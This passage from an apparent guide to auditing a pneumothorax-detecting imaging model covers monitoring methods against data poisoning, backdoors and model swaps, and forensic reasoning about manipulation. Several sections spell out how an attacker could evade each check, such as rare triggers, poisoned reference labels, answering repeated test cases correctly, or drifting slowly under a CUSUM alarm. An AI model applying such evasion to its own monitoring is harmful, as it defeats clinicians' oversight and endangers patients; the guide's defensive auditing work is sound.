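In the third, a model read cancer doctors' notes and inferred how well each patient could function in daily life. Many notes had no label, so the researchers used survival instead. Median survival was 1.87 years for patients in the range of scores that SUDO linked to good functioning and 0.68 years for those in the range linked to poor functioning. An auditor of the pneumothorax model could similarly check whether patients in the higher score ranges more often received a chest drain.

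None of these tests included an attack. Still, SUDO should help against a replaced model because its new classifiers learn from the images and don't rely on the suspect model's confidence. When Kiyasseh and colleagues overtrained a model on product reviews so that its scores became extreme, SUDO still tracked its performance. If a replacement model gave low scores to many collapsed lungs, the low-scoring group would start to look mixed.

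SUDO would probably miss a rare trigger. A backdoor that moves ten films of collapsed lungs into a low-scoring group of 5,000 leaves 99.8% of the group unchanged. SUDO also can't assess a single film, and it gives little information about a group of borderline films, where a value near zero is normal. For one uncertain range of scores in the clinical notes, the value changed from 0.05 to −0.05 when the researchers sampled 200 cases instead of 50.

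The trusted labels in steps 3 and 5 are the weakest point. In a simulation, randomly flipping half of the held-out labels cut the correlation from 0.99 to 0.33. That test is extreme because flipping half the labels at random leaves no information in them. With 20% random flips in a balanced set, a true difference of 0.35 would shrink to 0.21, which the auditor could still detect. Deliberate flips are worse, because an attacker who labels faint pneumothoraces "healthy" in both the training and held-out sets would make SUDO's results match the low scores that a poisoned model gives those films.

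### Estimate accuracy from the model's confidence

A much simpler method uses the scores alone. A model is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that 90% of films scoring 0.9 show a pneumothorax. With a threshold of 0.5, the model's confidence in each answer is then also the chance that the answer is right:

estimated accuracy = average of the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is each film's score

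If the model is 95% confident about 800 films and 60% confident about another 200, it should be right on about 760 + 120 = 880 of them, or 88%. Adding up the predicted probabilities of disease for the films it called healthy gives the expected number of missed cases.

The calculation's accuracy depends on how well the model's scores are calibrated. Developers can adjust the scores to match labelled data, but Kiyasseh and colleagues point out that the adjustment may fail when the patients or scanners change, and that the hospital lacks the labels needed to check it.

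Manipulation can raise the estimated accuracy while real accuracy falls. Suppose the original model gave 40 films of collapsed lungs a score of 0.95, and a tampered version gives them 0.01. The estimate then assumes 0.4 missed cases among these films, when there are actually 40. In a batch of 1,000 films, real accuracy falls by about 4 percentage points, but estimated accuracy rises slightly because the model is now 99% confident about those films instead of 95%. The altered images that Finlayson and colleagues made had much the same effect, since the classifiers stayed about as confident as before. A model trained on poisoned labels can also be confident in its wrong answers, because it was trained to treat them as correct. If the attacker also poisoned the labels that the developer used to check calibration, the check will pass.

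The scores can still reveal a changed threshold. If the number of pneumothoraces estimated from the scores is still about 50 per batch, but the software reports 20 positives instead of the usual 45, someone should check the configuration log.

### Solve for both tests' errors with Hui-Walter

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 how to estimate the accuracy of two tests when nobody knows which patients are ill. The method requires two groups of patients, with the disease more common in one group than in the other. In this invented example, 2,000 trauma patients and 2,000 other patients each have a lung ultrasound and a chest X-ray that the model reads.

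| Patients | Both positive | Only model positive | Only ultrasound positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma | 439 | 241 | 111 | 1,209 |
| Other | 153 | 207 | 97 | 1,543 |

Each row has four counts with a fixed total, so it supplies three independent numbers, and the two rows supply six. There are also six unknowns: the prevalence in each group, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Each count gives an equation. With *P* for prevalence, *m* for the model and *u* for ultrasound, the first is:

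share positive on both = *P* × *Se*(*m*) × *Se*(*u*) + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *Sp*(*m*)) × (1 − *Sp*(*u*))

Software solves the equations together and finds a prevalence of 30% in trauma patients and 10% in the others. It also finds a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 for the model, and a sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95 for ultrasound. For trauma patients, the formula gives 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.2195, which is 439 of 2,000. As with Dawid-Skene, the auditor has to discard a mirror-image solution.

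The method assumes that each test is equally accurate in both groups, which may not hold if trauma patients have larger pneumothoraces. Like Dawid-Skene, it assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If someone tampers only with the X-ray model, ultrasound keeps working as before, and the model's estimated sensitivity correctly falls from one quarter to the next.

In a variation of this example, a second X-ray model trained on the same poisoned dataset replaces ultrasound. A third of the pneumothoraces are small, and both models have learned to treat them exactly like healthy lungs. The first model still detects 90% of the larger ones and flags 10% of healthy films. Its true sensitivity is therefore two-thirds of 0.90 plus a third of 0.10, or 0.63. But the Hui-Walter equations fit the results perfectly with a sensitivity of 0.90, because patients with small pneumothoraces are counted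 as healthy in that solution. Adding more patients, or more groups of patients, would not correct this error.

The only trace is a one-third drop in estimated prevalence, from 30% to 20% in trauma patients and from 10% to 6.7% in the others. An auditor should compare those estimates with those from earlier years. Two models from different vendors can be trained on the same poisoned public dataset without either vendor knowing, so the second test should work by a different mechanism where possible. A radiologist who sees the model's answer before reading the film isn't an independent second test either.

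### Compare the answers with later radiology reports

If radiologists still report every film, their reports can serve as labels with little extra work. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) notes that asking radiologists to verify AI results as they work often meets resistance, so hospitals use the final report instead. The American College of Radiology (ACR) does this on a large scale in its Assess-AI registry (Coombs et al., 2026, reviewed in Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, 2026).

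Hospitals send the registry their AI results and anonymised reports. Large language models extract the findings from each report, and software calculates how often the AI and the report agree. ACR calls the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist annotated them.

Reports often omit findings. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) compared report-derived labels with experts' readings of the images for 2,160 cases from MIMIC-CXR. For an enlarged heart, agreement was close to zero. The labels missed 1,066 enlarged hearts. The report ruled out an enlarged heart in only 55 of those cases and didn't mention the finding in the other 1,011. If the auditor's software treats an unmentioned finding as absent, a model that correctly detects these hearts will seem to raise false alarms. If manipulation then makes the model ignore them, it will seem to improve.

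The radiologist may also copy the model's mistakes. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* measured agreement between people and AI at two NHS trusts, at ten points over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one site and rose at the other, and the researchers took the rise as a possible sign of growing reliance on the AI. Suppose a tampered model misses 40 pneumothoraces, 30 of which a radiologist working alone would catch. If the radiologist accepts the model's answer on 20 of those 30, the reports will contradict the model only ten times. The hospital can protect some of the evidence by asking radiologists to record a reading before they see the model's result, at least on a random sample of films.

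The errors reviewers can find depend on which cases they review. *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection* evaluated a commercial program on 332,809 head CT scans from 37 US practices. The program flagged 13,569 scans for bleeding in the skull, and radiologists who could not see its results then reviewed 200 of those, chosen at random. Their review could reveal false alarms, but not how many bleeds the program had missed among the other 319,000 or so scans.

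Volunteered feedback has a similar bias. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes 638 ratings from clinicians at the Montreal Heart Institute, of which 78.1% were positive. But the ratings covered only 14.9% of the AI's reports, and the researchers warn that clinicians look more often at cases that were flagged or that they disagree with, so the ratings can't be used to estimate accuracy.

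When software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, there is no later radiologist's report to compare with its output. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the films that the AI called normal. This is the most direct way to find missed disease, and an attacker can't predict which films they will read.

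### Wait for the patient's outcome

Some diagnoses become clear later, from a CT scan, an operation or the course of the illness. *Validation is not enough* reports that outcome labels for clinical AI take hours to months to arrive. If the hospital reads 500 films a day and follows patients for 90 days, it would use a tampered model on 45,000 films before the first patients completed follow-up.

A patient's condition may also change before a late test. Kadoury and colleagues describe a model that estimates heart function from an X-ray video of the coronary arteries. The reference standard was an ultrasound scan of the heart within seven days, and the model seemed to perform worse when that scan came more than two days later. The heart may have changed between the two tests, so both results could be right.

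The model can also affect which outcomes are confirmed, because the patients it clears may never have a confirming test. Confirmed outcomes will therefore make almost any model look sensitive, including one that an attacker has trained to miss small pneumothoraces. *Validation is not enough* recommends using signals that need no labels as early warnings, and outcomes as later confirmation. This approach suits an investigation of tampering because an attacker who can change the model will usually find it much harder to forge a CT scan made in another department three weeks later.

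### Insert cases with a known diagnosis

To test the model without waiting for outcomes, the hospital can collect films whose diagnosis a same-day CT scan confirmed, give them invented patient identities, and send them through the archive to the model alongside ordinary work. Staff must keep these test cases out of medical records, bills and reading queues.

If the model fails on a share *q* of cases of some kind, the chance that *n* such cases all pass is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the auditor needs:

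*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*)

| Share of cases the model gets wrong | Known-truth cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

When the failure rate *q* is low, the number of cases needed for a 95% chance of including at least one failure is roughly 3 divided by *q*. The same calculation applies to rereading a random sample of the films the model called normal. If one in 200 of these contains a missed pneumothorax, radiologists have to reread 598 films for a 95% chance of including at least one, and they still have to recognise it.

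The numbers hold only for cases like the ones inserted. An attack that affects only faint pneumothoraces will cause no extra failures on obvious ones, whether the test uses 299 cases or 3,000. Unfortunately, obvious cases are the easiest to collect, because doctors agree on them and someone has usually confirmed them.

Faint cases also need a different calculation, because even an untampered model will miss some of them, so a single miss doesn't prove tampering. If the model normally misses 20% and the attack raises this to 30%, the earlier sample-size formula for miss rates gives about 290 confirmed faint cases before the suspected change and another 290 after it, more than most hospitals will have. Later tests will never settle the diagnosis for some borderline films, so known-truth cases can't represent those films.

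An attacker may also learn to recognise the test. If the hospital sends the same 50 films every month under made-up names, anyone who can modify the model can make it answer those 50 correctly. The hospital should regularly replace old cases with new ones. Even a fresh set will not expose a backdoor unless a film happens to contain the trigger.

Scoring the same film again can reveal a change in the system even when the auditor doesn't know the diagnosis. A fixed model on the same computer should give the same file the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. If last month's score was 0.62 and today's is 0.48, something in the system has changed. A few borderline films are well suited to this check because a small change in the model is more likely to move their scores.

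### Run a trusted earlier version alongside

The hospital can extend this check to all its patients by keeping a fingerprinted copy of the last approved model and running it on the same films as the current one. If the vendor says nothing has changed, any real difference in scores is a reason to investigate. After a genuine update, the scores will differ, so the auditor has to look at how they differ.

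For example, two versions might disagree on 60 of 1,000 films. If 45 of those changed from "pneumothorax" to "healthy" and only 15 changed the other way, chance is an unlikely explanation. If changes in either direction were equally likely, an imbalance this large would occur less than once in 1,000 times. A higher threshold for reporting pneumothorax could have caused it without any tampering, but that should affect every hospital and patient group to some extent. If 40 of the 45 films came from patients under 20, the auditor should investigate what the model learned about young patients from the update. The same comparison could have helped expose the flipped pneumonia labels.

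The hospital can make the comparison before anyone relies on the update. Kadoury and colleagues first run each model in silent mode, where it reads real cases but clinicians don't see the results. If a problem appears later and isn't resolved, they go back to an earlier version.

All of this depends on the earlier version being clean. If both versions were built from the same backdoored base model, they will agree on inputs that contain the trigger. Comparing the deployed model with a group of models that have different origins gives some protection. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* uses an ensemble of other models to monitor a program that detects bleeding in the skull, one case at a time. As with the Hui-Walter method, agreement is reassuring only if the models did not learn from the same poisoned data.

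### Make changes that should not matter

A consistency test makes a harmless change to a film and checks whether the diagnosis stays the same. The software might rotate the film by one degree, brighten it slightly or trim a few pixels from the edge. It then runs the model on each copy and records the largest change in the score. The auditor compares the results with those from the approved version of the model on the same films.

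This test can catch some fragile attacks. If a small mark near the edge of an image triggers a backdoor, trimming the edge may remove the mark and change the answer from "healthy" back to "pneumothorax". The test may also expose someone who rotated a film to get a favourable answer, since rotating it back should not change the diagnosis. But an attacker can train a backdoor to work wherever the mark appears. A model that learned from poisoned labels will usually pass too, because it gives the same wrong answer to every copy.

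The auditor first has to establish that the change to the image is harmless. Blurring could erase the faint line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung, and the model would then be right to change its answer. Scores for borderline films also cross the threshold easily, so a move from 0.49 to 0.51 means very little even though it changes the diagnosis. A move from 0.10 to 0.85 needs an explanation.

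Even without manipulation, a language model in San Diego answered some questions less consistently than others. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) records its answers when it repeatedly read the same patients' notes to complete reports on the treatment of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its answers agreed 100% of the time on whether a patient was pregnant, but only 86.4% of the time on whether the notes described an infection, which took more interpretation. An auditor should expect the same of an imaging model and set separate limits for clear and disputed films.

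### Keep logs that allow comparison by group and site

Many of these comparisons are possible later only if the hospital recorded enough at the time. Noori and colleagues designed a standard record for this, called MedLog. Each time someone or something runs a model, MedLog creates a record with nine fields:

- a header with the time and an event number
- the model and its version
- the user or program that ran it
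- the patient or other subject
- the inputs
- internal details such as confidence scores
- the output
- the outcome, when known
- feedback from users

Software can add outcomes to a record months later, so the record can link a film to a CT scan taken after the model analyzed the film.

The University Hospital of Bern used MedLog in its intensive care unit with BEACON, a model that warns of failing circulation or breathing. BEACON updated its predictions every five minutes, which produced 223,840 records from 212 patients in 114 days. Bern had an advantage over the pneumothorax hospital because blood tests and monitors soon showed whether a patient's circulation had failed.

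The records revealed a fault that nobody had noticed at the bedside. BEACON used blood lactate, which rises when circulation fails. As the last lactate test got older, the predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01, even in patients whose condition worsened within the next eight hours. The model had partly learned that doctors order fewer tests for patients they aren't worried about. Nobody had attacked it, but an attacker could make a model confidently wrong in a similar way by delaying test data.

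The Bern team also found that doctors ordered more lactate tests after an alarm. 74% of patients had a test within four hours, compared with 60% at similar times without an alarm. The researchers acknowledge that this may be because the patients were getting sicker. But if the alarms prompted the tests, they also helped produce the labels later used to judge the model.

When Noori and colleagues divided the records by patient group, BEACON's AUROC for circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. For respiratory failure, it was 0.97 for patients under 50 and 0.82 for those aged 65 or older. They then tracked the gap between the sexes over 18-day periods with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small departures from normal until they become hard to dismiss:

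*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + *xₜ* − *μ* − *k*)

Here *xₜ* is the gap in period *t*, *μ* is the usual gap, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. In Bern, *k* was half of the usual standard deviation, and the alarm went off when the sum reached four standard deviations. Suppose the usual gap between two hospitals' rates of positive films is 1 percentage point, with a standard deviation of 2. The allowance is then 1 point and the alarm is at 8. If an attack widens the gap to 4 points, each period adds 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, and the sum reaches 8 in the fourth period. An attack that widens the gap by 1 point or less adds nothing on average, so an attacker willing to work slowly could stay below the allowance.

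The alarm in Bern went off once, in early February 2026, when the sum reached 0.231 against a limit of 0.225. The sum soon fell back, and the researchers attributed the alarm to the small number of patients in each period. The limit was uncertain because they had estimated normal variation from only two periods. An attack already under way during those periods would have counted as normal.

Overall performance figures can hide large errors in small groups. In New York, MedLog recorded 2,914,264 predictions of whether patients would miss their appointments. For evening appointments, the model predicted that 31.7% of patients would not come, but 58.5% did not. These appointments were 0.07% of the total, so the errors barely affected the overall figures. For an imaging model, the hospital should record the site, scanner, patient group, threshold and type of film, and keep complete records for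 long enough to compare small groups.

MedLog was designed for general monitoring, so auditors need some additions to detect tampering. For large inputs such as images, a record may hold only a reference to the file. If someone changes the file, the reference will lead to the altered version, so the record should also contain fingerprints of the image and the model. The log itself also needs protection. In MedLog, programs send messages through a write-only connection. Nirujan and colleagues describe systems that combine the fingerprints of data, settings and model into one overall fingerprint and store it in a shared ledger. If any of the three later changes, the overall fingerprint will no longer match the stored one.

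### Match the method to the manipulation

Kiyasseh and colleagues tested SUDO on distribution shift but not on attacks. FAMOS tracked only ordinary changes in images, model outputs and people's behaviour. Noori and colleagues suggest that MedLog could reveal the effects of manipulated training data, but none of their four deployments tested this. Entries marked "inferred" in the table are based on how the method works, not on an experiment with an attacker.

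| Method | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss | Evidence against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUDO | A replaced or poisoned model that gives many diseased films low scores | Rare triggers; attacks that also poisoned the trusted labels | None; tested on distribution shift only |
| Model's own confidence | A moved threshold | Confident errors from altered inputs or poisoned labels | Poor; confidence stayed high in Finlayson and colleagues' attacks |
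| Hui-Walter | A loss of accuracy that the second test does not share | Errors from a common poisoned source | Inferred |
| Later radiology reports | A replaced model or altered scores, if radiologists read independently | Errors that radiologists copy or reports omit | Inferred |
| Delayed outcomes | Missed disease that later care uncovers | Patients whom nobody tests again | Inferred |
| Known-truth cases | A replaced model, a moved threshold, or poisoning that affects similar cases | Backdoors without the trigger; attacks on borderline films | Clean labels exposed the harm in the flipped pneumonia experiment |
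| Trusted earlier version | A swapped file or a poisoned update | A flaw that both versions share | Inferred |
| Consistency tests | Fragile alterations and triggers | Poisoned labels; triggers that survive the change | A related check with random noise caught most simple altered images |
| Logs by group and site | A sudden change, or one concentrated in a group or hospital | Slow or widely spread changes; attacks present from the start | None; tested on ordinary change only |

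## Decide between manipulation, honest disagreement and ordinary change

Suppose the vendor of the pneumothorax model is preparing its yearly update and runs a label check on the new films. The check flags about 100 films from each hospital except one, where it flags 300, mostly children's films labelled "healthy". An attacker could have caused the difference, but so could a new scanner, an unusually strict radiologist or a faulty labelling program.

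*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), a Royal Statistical Society report on medical staff suspected of harming patients, warns investigators not to consider only misconduct and coincidence, because any evidence against coincidence would then look like evidence of misconduct. In one of its examples, a rise in deaths on an English neonatal ward aroused suspicion until a statistician worked out when the rise began and a neonatologist recognised the date as the day the ward changed its supplier of milk formula.

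### What each explanation predicts

The auditor should write down the rival explanations before looking for evidence, along with what each one predicts.

| Explanation | Time | Site | Readers | Patient group | File history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest disagreement | Steady | Wherever borderline films are common | New readers also split, or one original reader was stricter than the rest | Groups with more borderline films | Intact; label matches the report |
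| Labelling mistakes | Starts with a new annotator or program version | Every site that uses them | New readers agree with one another and contradict the label | May follow the wording or language of reports | Routine entries; rerunning the program repeats the errors |
| Distribution shift | Starts with a new scanner, protocol or mix of patients | The site or scanner that changed | Radiologists mostly read the films as well as before | Whoever uses that site or scanner | Fingerprints match; equipment details change |
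| Irrelevant cue | Learned in training; appears when the cue's link to the disease changes | Follows the scanner or marking | Readers see nothing that explains the model's answer | Groups that happen to have the cue | Intact; the cue was there at capture |
| Existing inequality in care | Older than the model | Many sites | Doctors' own diagnoses show the same gap | Groups with poorer access to care | Intact; fewer or later follow-up tests |
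| Manipulation | Starts after an update or after someone gains access | Wherever that person had access | New readers contradict the labels mostly in one direction | Whichever group the attacker chose | Mismatched fingerprints or unexplained edits, unless the tampering came before the records |

A faulty labelling program and an attacker can look alike in every column except the last. Distribution shift can also resemble tampering. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. At the same threshold, it flagged 23.5% of the images from a Siemens machine and 5.0% of those from a Philips machine. After adjustment for age, breast density and other differences between the women, the average scores still differed by about 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

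If a clinic replaced its Siemens machine with the Philips one, its share of positives would fall by almost four-fifths, as if someone had raised the threshold. A record of the switch in the equipment log and an unchanged model fingerprint would suggest that the new machine, rather than tampering, caused the drop. The change would still be dangerous, because the program missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips images, compared with 2 of 62 on the Siemens images.

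Such shifts also occur in large, well-prepared projects. When Google tried its mammography system on live cases at 12 British sites, the data had shifted enough that the threshold needed recalibrating, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Software updates are another ordinary cause of change. Approved commercial models receive them regularly, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The auditor therefore needs the date of every version.

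Abtahi and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, in which a hospital dismisses poisoning as a known inequality in care. As an example of a real inequality, they cite a race-based formula for kidney function that delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation for decades, until its removal in 2022. A model trained on records from that period could learn the delay without any attack. An old inequality should appear at many hospitals and in records from before the model existed. If the gap between patient groups suddenly widens at one hospital after a model update, the old inequality doesn't explain the change.

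Abtahi and colleagues expect poisoning to cause a sudden rise in disagreement between models. They expect this rise to affect one patient group, cluster near particular decision boundaries, and not fit natural drift, but they have not tested this. A new scanner at a children's clinic could also cause a sudden change in one group, so the auditor would still need the file history.

### A classifier that recognised the scanner

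An irrelevant cue is an image feature that is unrelated to the disease but helped the model predict the labels in training. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) documents a case in classifiers for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. The classifiers used photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the sound waves that come back.

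The scanners were all the same model from the same manufacturer, but each left its own traces in the images, such as ring-shaped noise or streaks from broken sensors. Even after the researchers corrected these faults, a network could tell two scanners apart with an AUROC of 1.0. The AUROC was still 0.98 when the network was given only a patch of tissue 3 millimetres square, imaged at several wavelengths.

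The researchers then trained disease classifiers on data in which one scanner had a larger share of the sick patients. The correlation between scanner and disease had a magnitude of 0.5, which in a balanced dataset would mean that 75% of the patients on one scanner were sick and 25% on the other. The classifier did well on test images with the same imbalance, but its AUROC fell steadily as the imbalance in the test images weakened and then reversed. It tended to label images from the first scanner "diseased" and images from the second "healthy". When the scanner matched the disease perfectly in training, the classifier's answers depended entirely on the scanner.

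An auditor could easily mistake this for a backdoor, because the model passes its developer's tests, then gives wrong answers whenever an image contains a faint pattern with no medical meaning. The researchers' heat maps also show that as the imbalance in training grew, the areas that influenced the classifier moved from the middle of the tissue towards the edges and the space above the skin, including an arc of noise that an investigator might take for a planted trigger.

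The scanner's history would help settle the question. Test images of plain water also revealed differences between the scanners, so an auditor can check whether a suspicious pattern appears when there is no patient. An innocent pattern should also be present in the scanner's own copies of old images, including those taken before anyone collected the training data. The auditor can also retrain the classifier on data with no link between scanner and disease. When Bender and colleagues did this, the classifier worked about equally well on both scanners.

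These tests can show that the pattern is natural, but not that the imbalance was an accident. Someone could have created the imbalance on purpose by choosing which patients' images to contribute, without changing any files. The auditor would have to find out who selected the cases and why.

A cue can also come from routine care. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites a study in which a classifier rated several harmless moles as more suspicious when the skin beside them was marked. A dishonest dermatologist could draw such a mark deliberately, and the image would look the same.

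### Preserve the evidence before changing anything

The auditor should begin by copying everything that might change: the images, labels, original reports, model file, threshold, software versions and access logs. Each copy needs a digital fingerprint and a record of who has handled it. Someone who had no part in building or running the model should keep the copies. Routine deletion of old logs also has to stop, because the most useful evidence may be a record of an edit made months ago.

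Next, the vendor should freeze updates. Retraining during an investigation could remove the fault before anyone understands it, or spread it to other hospitals. During the freeze, the hospital can still stop using the suspect model, either by returning to an earlier version or by having radiologists read every film without the model.

The auditor can then check where the 300 flagged films and their labels came from by comparing image fingerprints, reading the original reports and listing the accounts that entered or edited the labels. A quick test is to rerun the same version of the labelling program on the reports. If it produces the same wrong labels, the program is probably at fault, and the auditor should find out whether anyone altered it.

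The auditor should also list everything else that changed at about the same time, including staff, scanners, referral rules and software. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* recommends getting this information from experts outside the institution, because managers may prefer blaming one employee to examining their own staffing decisions. A vendor has a similar interest in blaming the hospital.

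### Re-read flagged and matched films blind

Different radiologists should then read the flagged films without seeing the original labels or the model's answers. They also shouldn't know which films are under suspicion, because knowing can change how they read them. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a pilot study of earlier mammograms from women whose cancers were diagnosed between screening rounds. Reviewers who knew about the later diagnoses were more likely to call some of the mammograms positive than reviewers who saw the same images in their routine work.

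Small shifts in judgement can greatly strengthen a false case. In an invented example from the Royal Statistical Society's report, a ward has 100 deaths in the year before a nurse arrives and 200 in the year after, for reasons unrelated to the nurse. Fair reviewers would call 10% of the deaths suspicious in both years, which gives 10 in the first year and 20 in the second. If suspicion of the nurse leads them to call 5% suspicious in the first year and 15% in the second, the counts become 5 and 30, a sixfold increase instead of a twofold one. The report adds that warning people about bias, or telling them to ignore it, isn't enough to prevent it. It recommends that one lead investigator know the whole case and give each specialist only the information they need.

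The auditor therefore has to mix in films that the check did not flag. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* added 90 normal mammograms so that the three readers would not assume there was always something to find. In an audit, the added films should also match the flagged ones in hospital, scanner, date and patient age. If most of the flagged films show children and the others show adults, readers can guess which ones were flagged. Any difference in the results could also arise because children's films are harder to read.

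Matched films also provide a baseline. Suppose the new readers contradict the labels of 45 out of 100 flagged films. This means little if they also contradict the labels of 43 out of 100 matched films. If they contradict only 10 of the matched films' labels, the flagged labels are unusual.

This result still doesn't show manipulation, because the check chose films whose labels looked wrong, and readers would contradict more of those than usual even in honest data. The auditor also needs flagged and matched films from a hospital that raised no alarm. If readers there contradict 44 of 100 flagged films and 9 of 100 matched ones, the check is working the same way at both hospitals, and the suspect hospital may simply have more difficult films. An attacker who relabelled only borderline films could also produce this result. If the second hospital's figures are 15 and 9, the labels at the suspect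 hospital need another explanation. The comparison also helps if the check missed some false labels at the suspect hospital, since those could be among its matched films and make its baseline too high.

Readers should see the history and discuss the cases only after they have recorded their answers. *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* followed this order. Five radiologists, without extra information, first scored 110 earlier examinations of women who were later diagnosed with cancer. They then discussed the 57 examinations that at least one of them had found suspicious, with the later images and tissue results available.

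### Retrain without the suspect source

If the labels from one hospital caused the model's errors, a model trained without them should make fewer. The vendor can train several models on all the data and several more without the suspect hospital's films, then test them on cases where the truth is known.

This test needs a control too, because removing any hospital changes the model. Suppose models trained on data from every hospital miss 35% of confirmed pneumothoraces in children. They miss 21% when trained without the suspect hospital, and 34% when trained without another hospital of similar size that treats about as many children. The suspect hospital's films are probably responsible for much of the problem. If both removals had lowered the miss rate to 21%, the auditor would have to look for something the two hospitals share.

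This test can't distinguish an attacker from a faulty labelling program, because removing the hospital's data removes the effects of both. It also won't remove a backdoor in the base model unless the vendor retrains from a different base model.

### Compare hospitals within privacy law

Much of this evidence comes from other hospitals, and Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law makes it hard to get. Their main examples are HIPAA in the US and the GDPR in the EU. Poisoning may be visible only when someone compares records across many patients or hospitals, but most institutions avoid searching identifiable records for anomalies on a large scale because they fear breaking the rules. The researchers also say that investigators need evidence to justify such a search but can get that evidence only by searching.

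The problem is greatest in the hypothetical attack with recruited patients, because a hospital would have to look for suspicious people among its genuine patients. That could lead to discrimination or refusal of care. An audit of X-ray labels is less intrusive because it checks a dataset for faults and involves no decisions about any patient's treatment.

Both laws also have exceptions. Abtahi and colleagues explain that HIPAA allows hospitals to use records for their own operations or for research under certain conditions, which can include ethics approval, removal of identifying details and a data-use agreement. The GDPR permits some processing for legitimate interests and has a separate provision for certain uses of health data. The researchers conclude that the obstacles are "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers", and note that their analysis isn't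 legal advice. Hospitals can save time by signing data-use agreements before an incident, while nobody is under suspicion or working to a deadline.

Technical measures can reduce how much data hospitals have to share. Each hospital can run the same label check on its own computers and share only totals, such as the number of films flagged per scanner and age band. If nine hospitals each report about 100 flagged films and the tenth reports 300, the outlier is clear without anyone sending an X-ray. Radiologists at each hospital can re-read their own films and share only the counts.

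Totals have two weaknesses, however. Hospitals often withhold very small counts to protect patients, which could hide an attack on a small group. Someone who controls a hospital's data could also report false totals. An outside auditor should therefore be able to visit and rerun the check on the original files.

Federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model by sending changes to the model instead of patient records, makes this harder. Abtahi and colleagues point out that privacy protections may also prevent anyone from inspecting an individual hospital's changes. The hospitals could agree in advance to keep fingerprinted copies of their own changes, which an auditor could open only after an alarm.

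### Work out the probability of manipulation

Bayes' rule shows how far each piece of evidence should move the auditor's opinion. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone has manipulated one yearly update in 1,000. The odds of manipulation are then 1 to 999. For each new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if there was manipulation than if there wasn't. Suppose the alarm goes off for 90% of manipulated updates and 5% of untouched ones, a ratio of 18. If 1 in 1,000 updates is manipulated, the odds of manipulation after an alarm rise from 1:999 to 18:999, which is a probability of about 1.8%.

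Next, blinded readers contradict the flagged labels far more often than the matched ones. If this result is 20 times more likely after manipulation than without it, the odds of manipulation become 360 to 999, a probability of about 26%. Finally, the provenance check shows that the stored labels don't match the signed originals. If this mismatch is 100 times more likely after manipulation, the odds become 36,000 to 999, a probability of about 97%.

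These results depend heavily on the assumed rate of manipulation, which nobody has measured. If manipulation affects one update in 10,000, the same evidence gives a 78% probability of manipulation. If it affects one in 100, the probability is 99.7%. An auditor should therefore report the probability for several assumed rates.

### Check whether the evidence shares a cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the three pieces of evidence are independent, both when there was manipulation and when there wasn't. But one innocent fault can produce all three. Suppose a faulty labelling program caused 2,000 of the 4,995 false alarms expected among 100,000 updates, and readers contradict its labels as often as they contradict an attacker's, here 80% of the time. Suppose also that in half of those cases the program overwrote the stored labels, so they no longer match the originals.

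The table shows the same 100,000 updates with and without this fault. For the other untouched updates, readers contradict the labels 4% of the time, and 0.9% of those have a mismatch. Manipulated updates have a mismatch 90% of the time.

| Evidence so far | Manipulated updates remaining | Untouched updates remaining, evidence independent | Chance of manipulation | Untouched updates remaining, shared fault | Chance of manipulation |
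|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Alarm | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Readers contradict the labels | 72 | 200 | 26% | 1,720 | 4.0% |
| Labels don't match the originals | 65 | 2 | 97% | 801 | 7.5% |

The same three findings now give a probability of 7.5% instead of 97%. The readers were right about the labels and the mismatch was real, but both findings mostly confirmed that the labelling program was faulty.

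To avoid this error, the auditor has to ask how likely each new finding would be under the innocent explanations that fit the earlier evidence. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* states the same rule for evidence presented partway through a trial, and warns that an expert who knows about the suspicion may let it influence their findings, so that the court counts it twice. Readers who know which films the check flagged could cause the same double counting in an audit.

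A test is more useful if its result depends on which of the remaining explanations is true. If the auditor reruns the labelling program on the original reports and gets the correct labels, that rules out a program fault and raises the probability of manipulation to about 98%.

### Protect patients early and accuse people late

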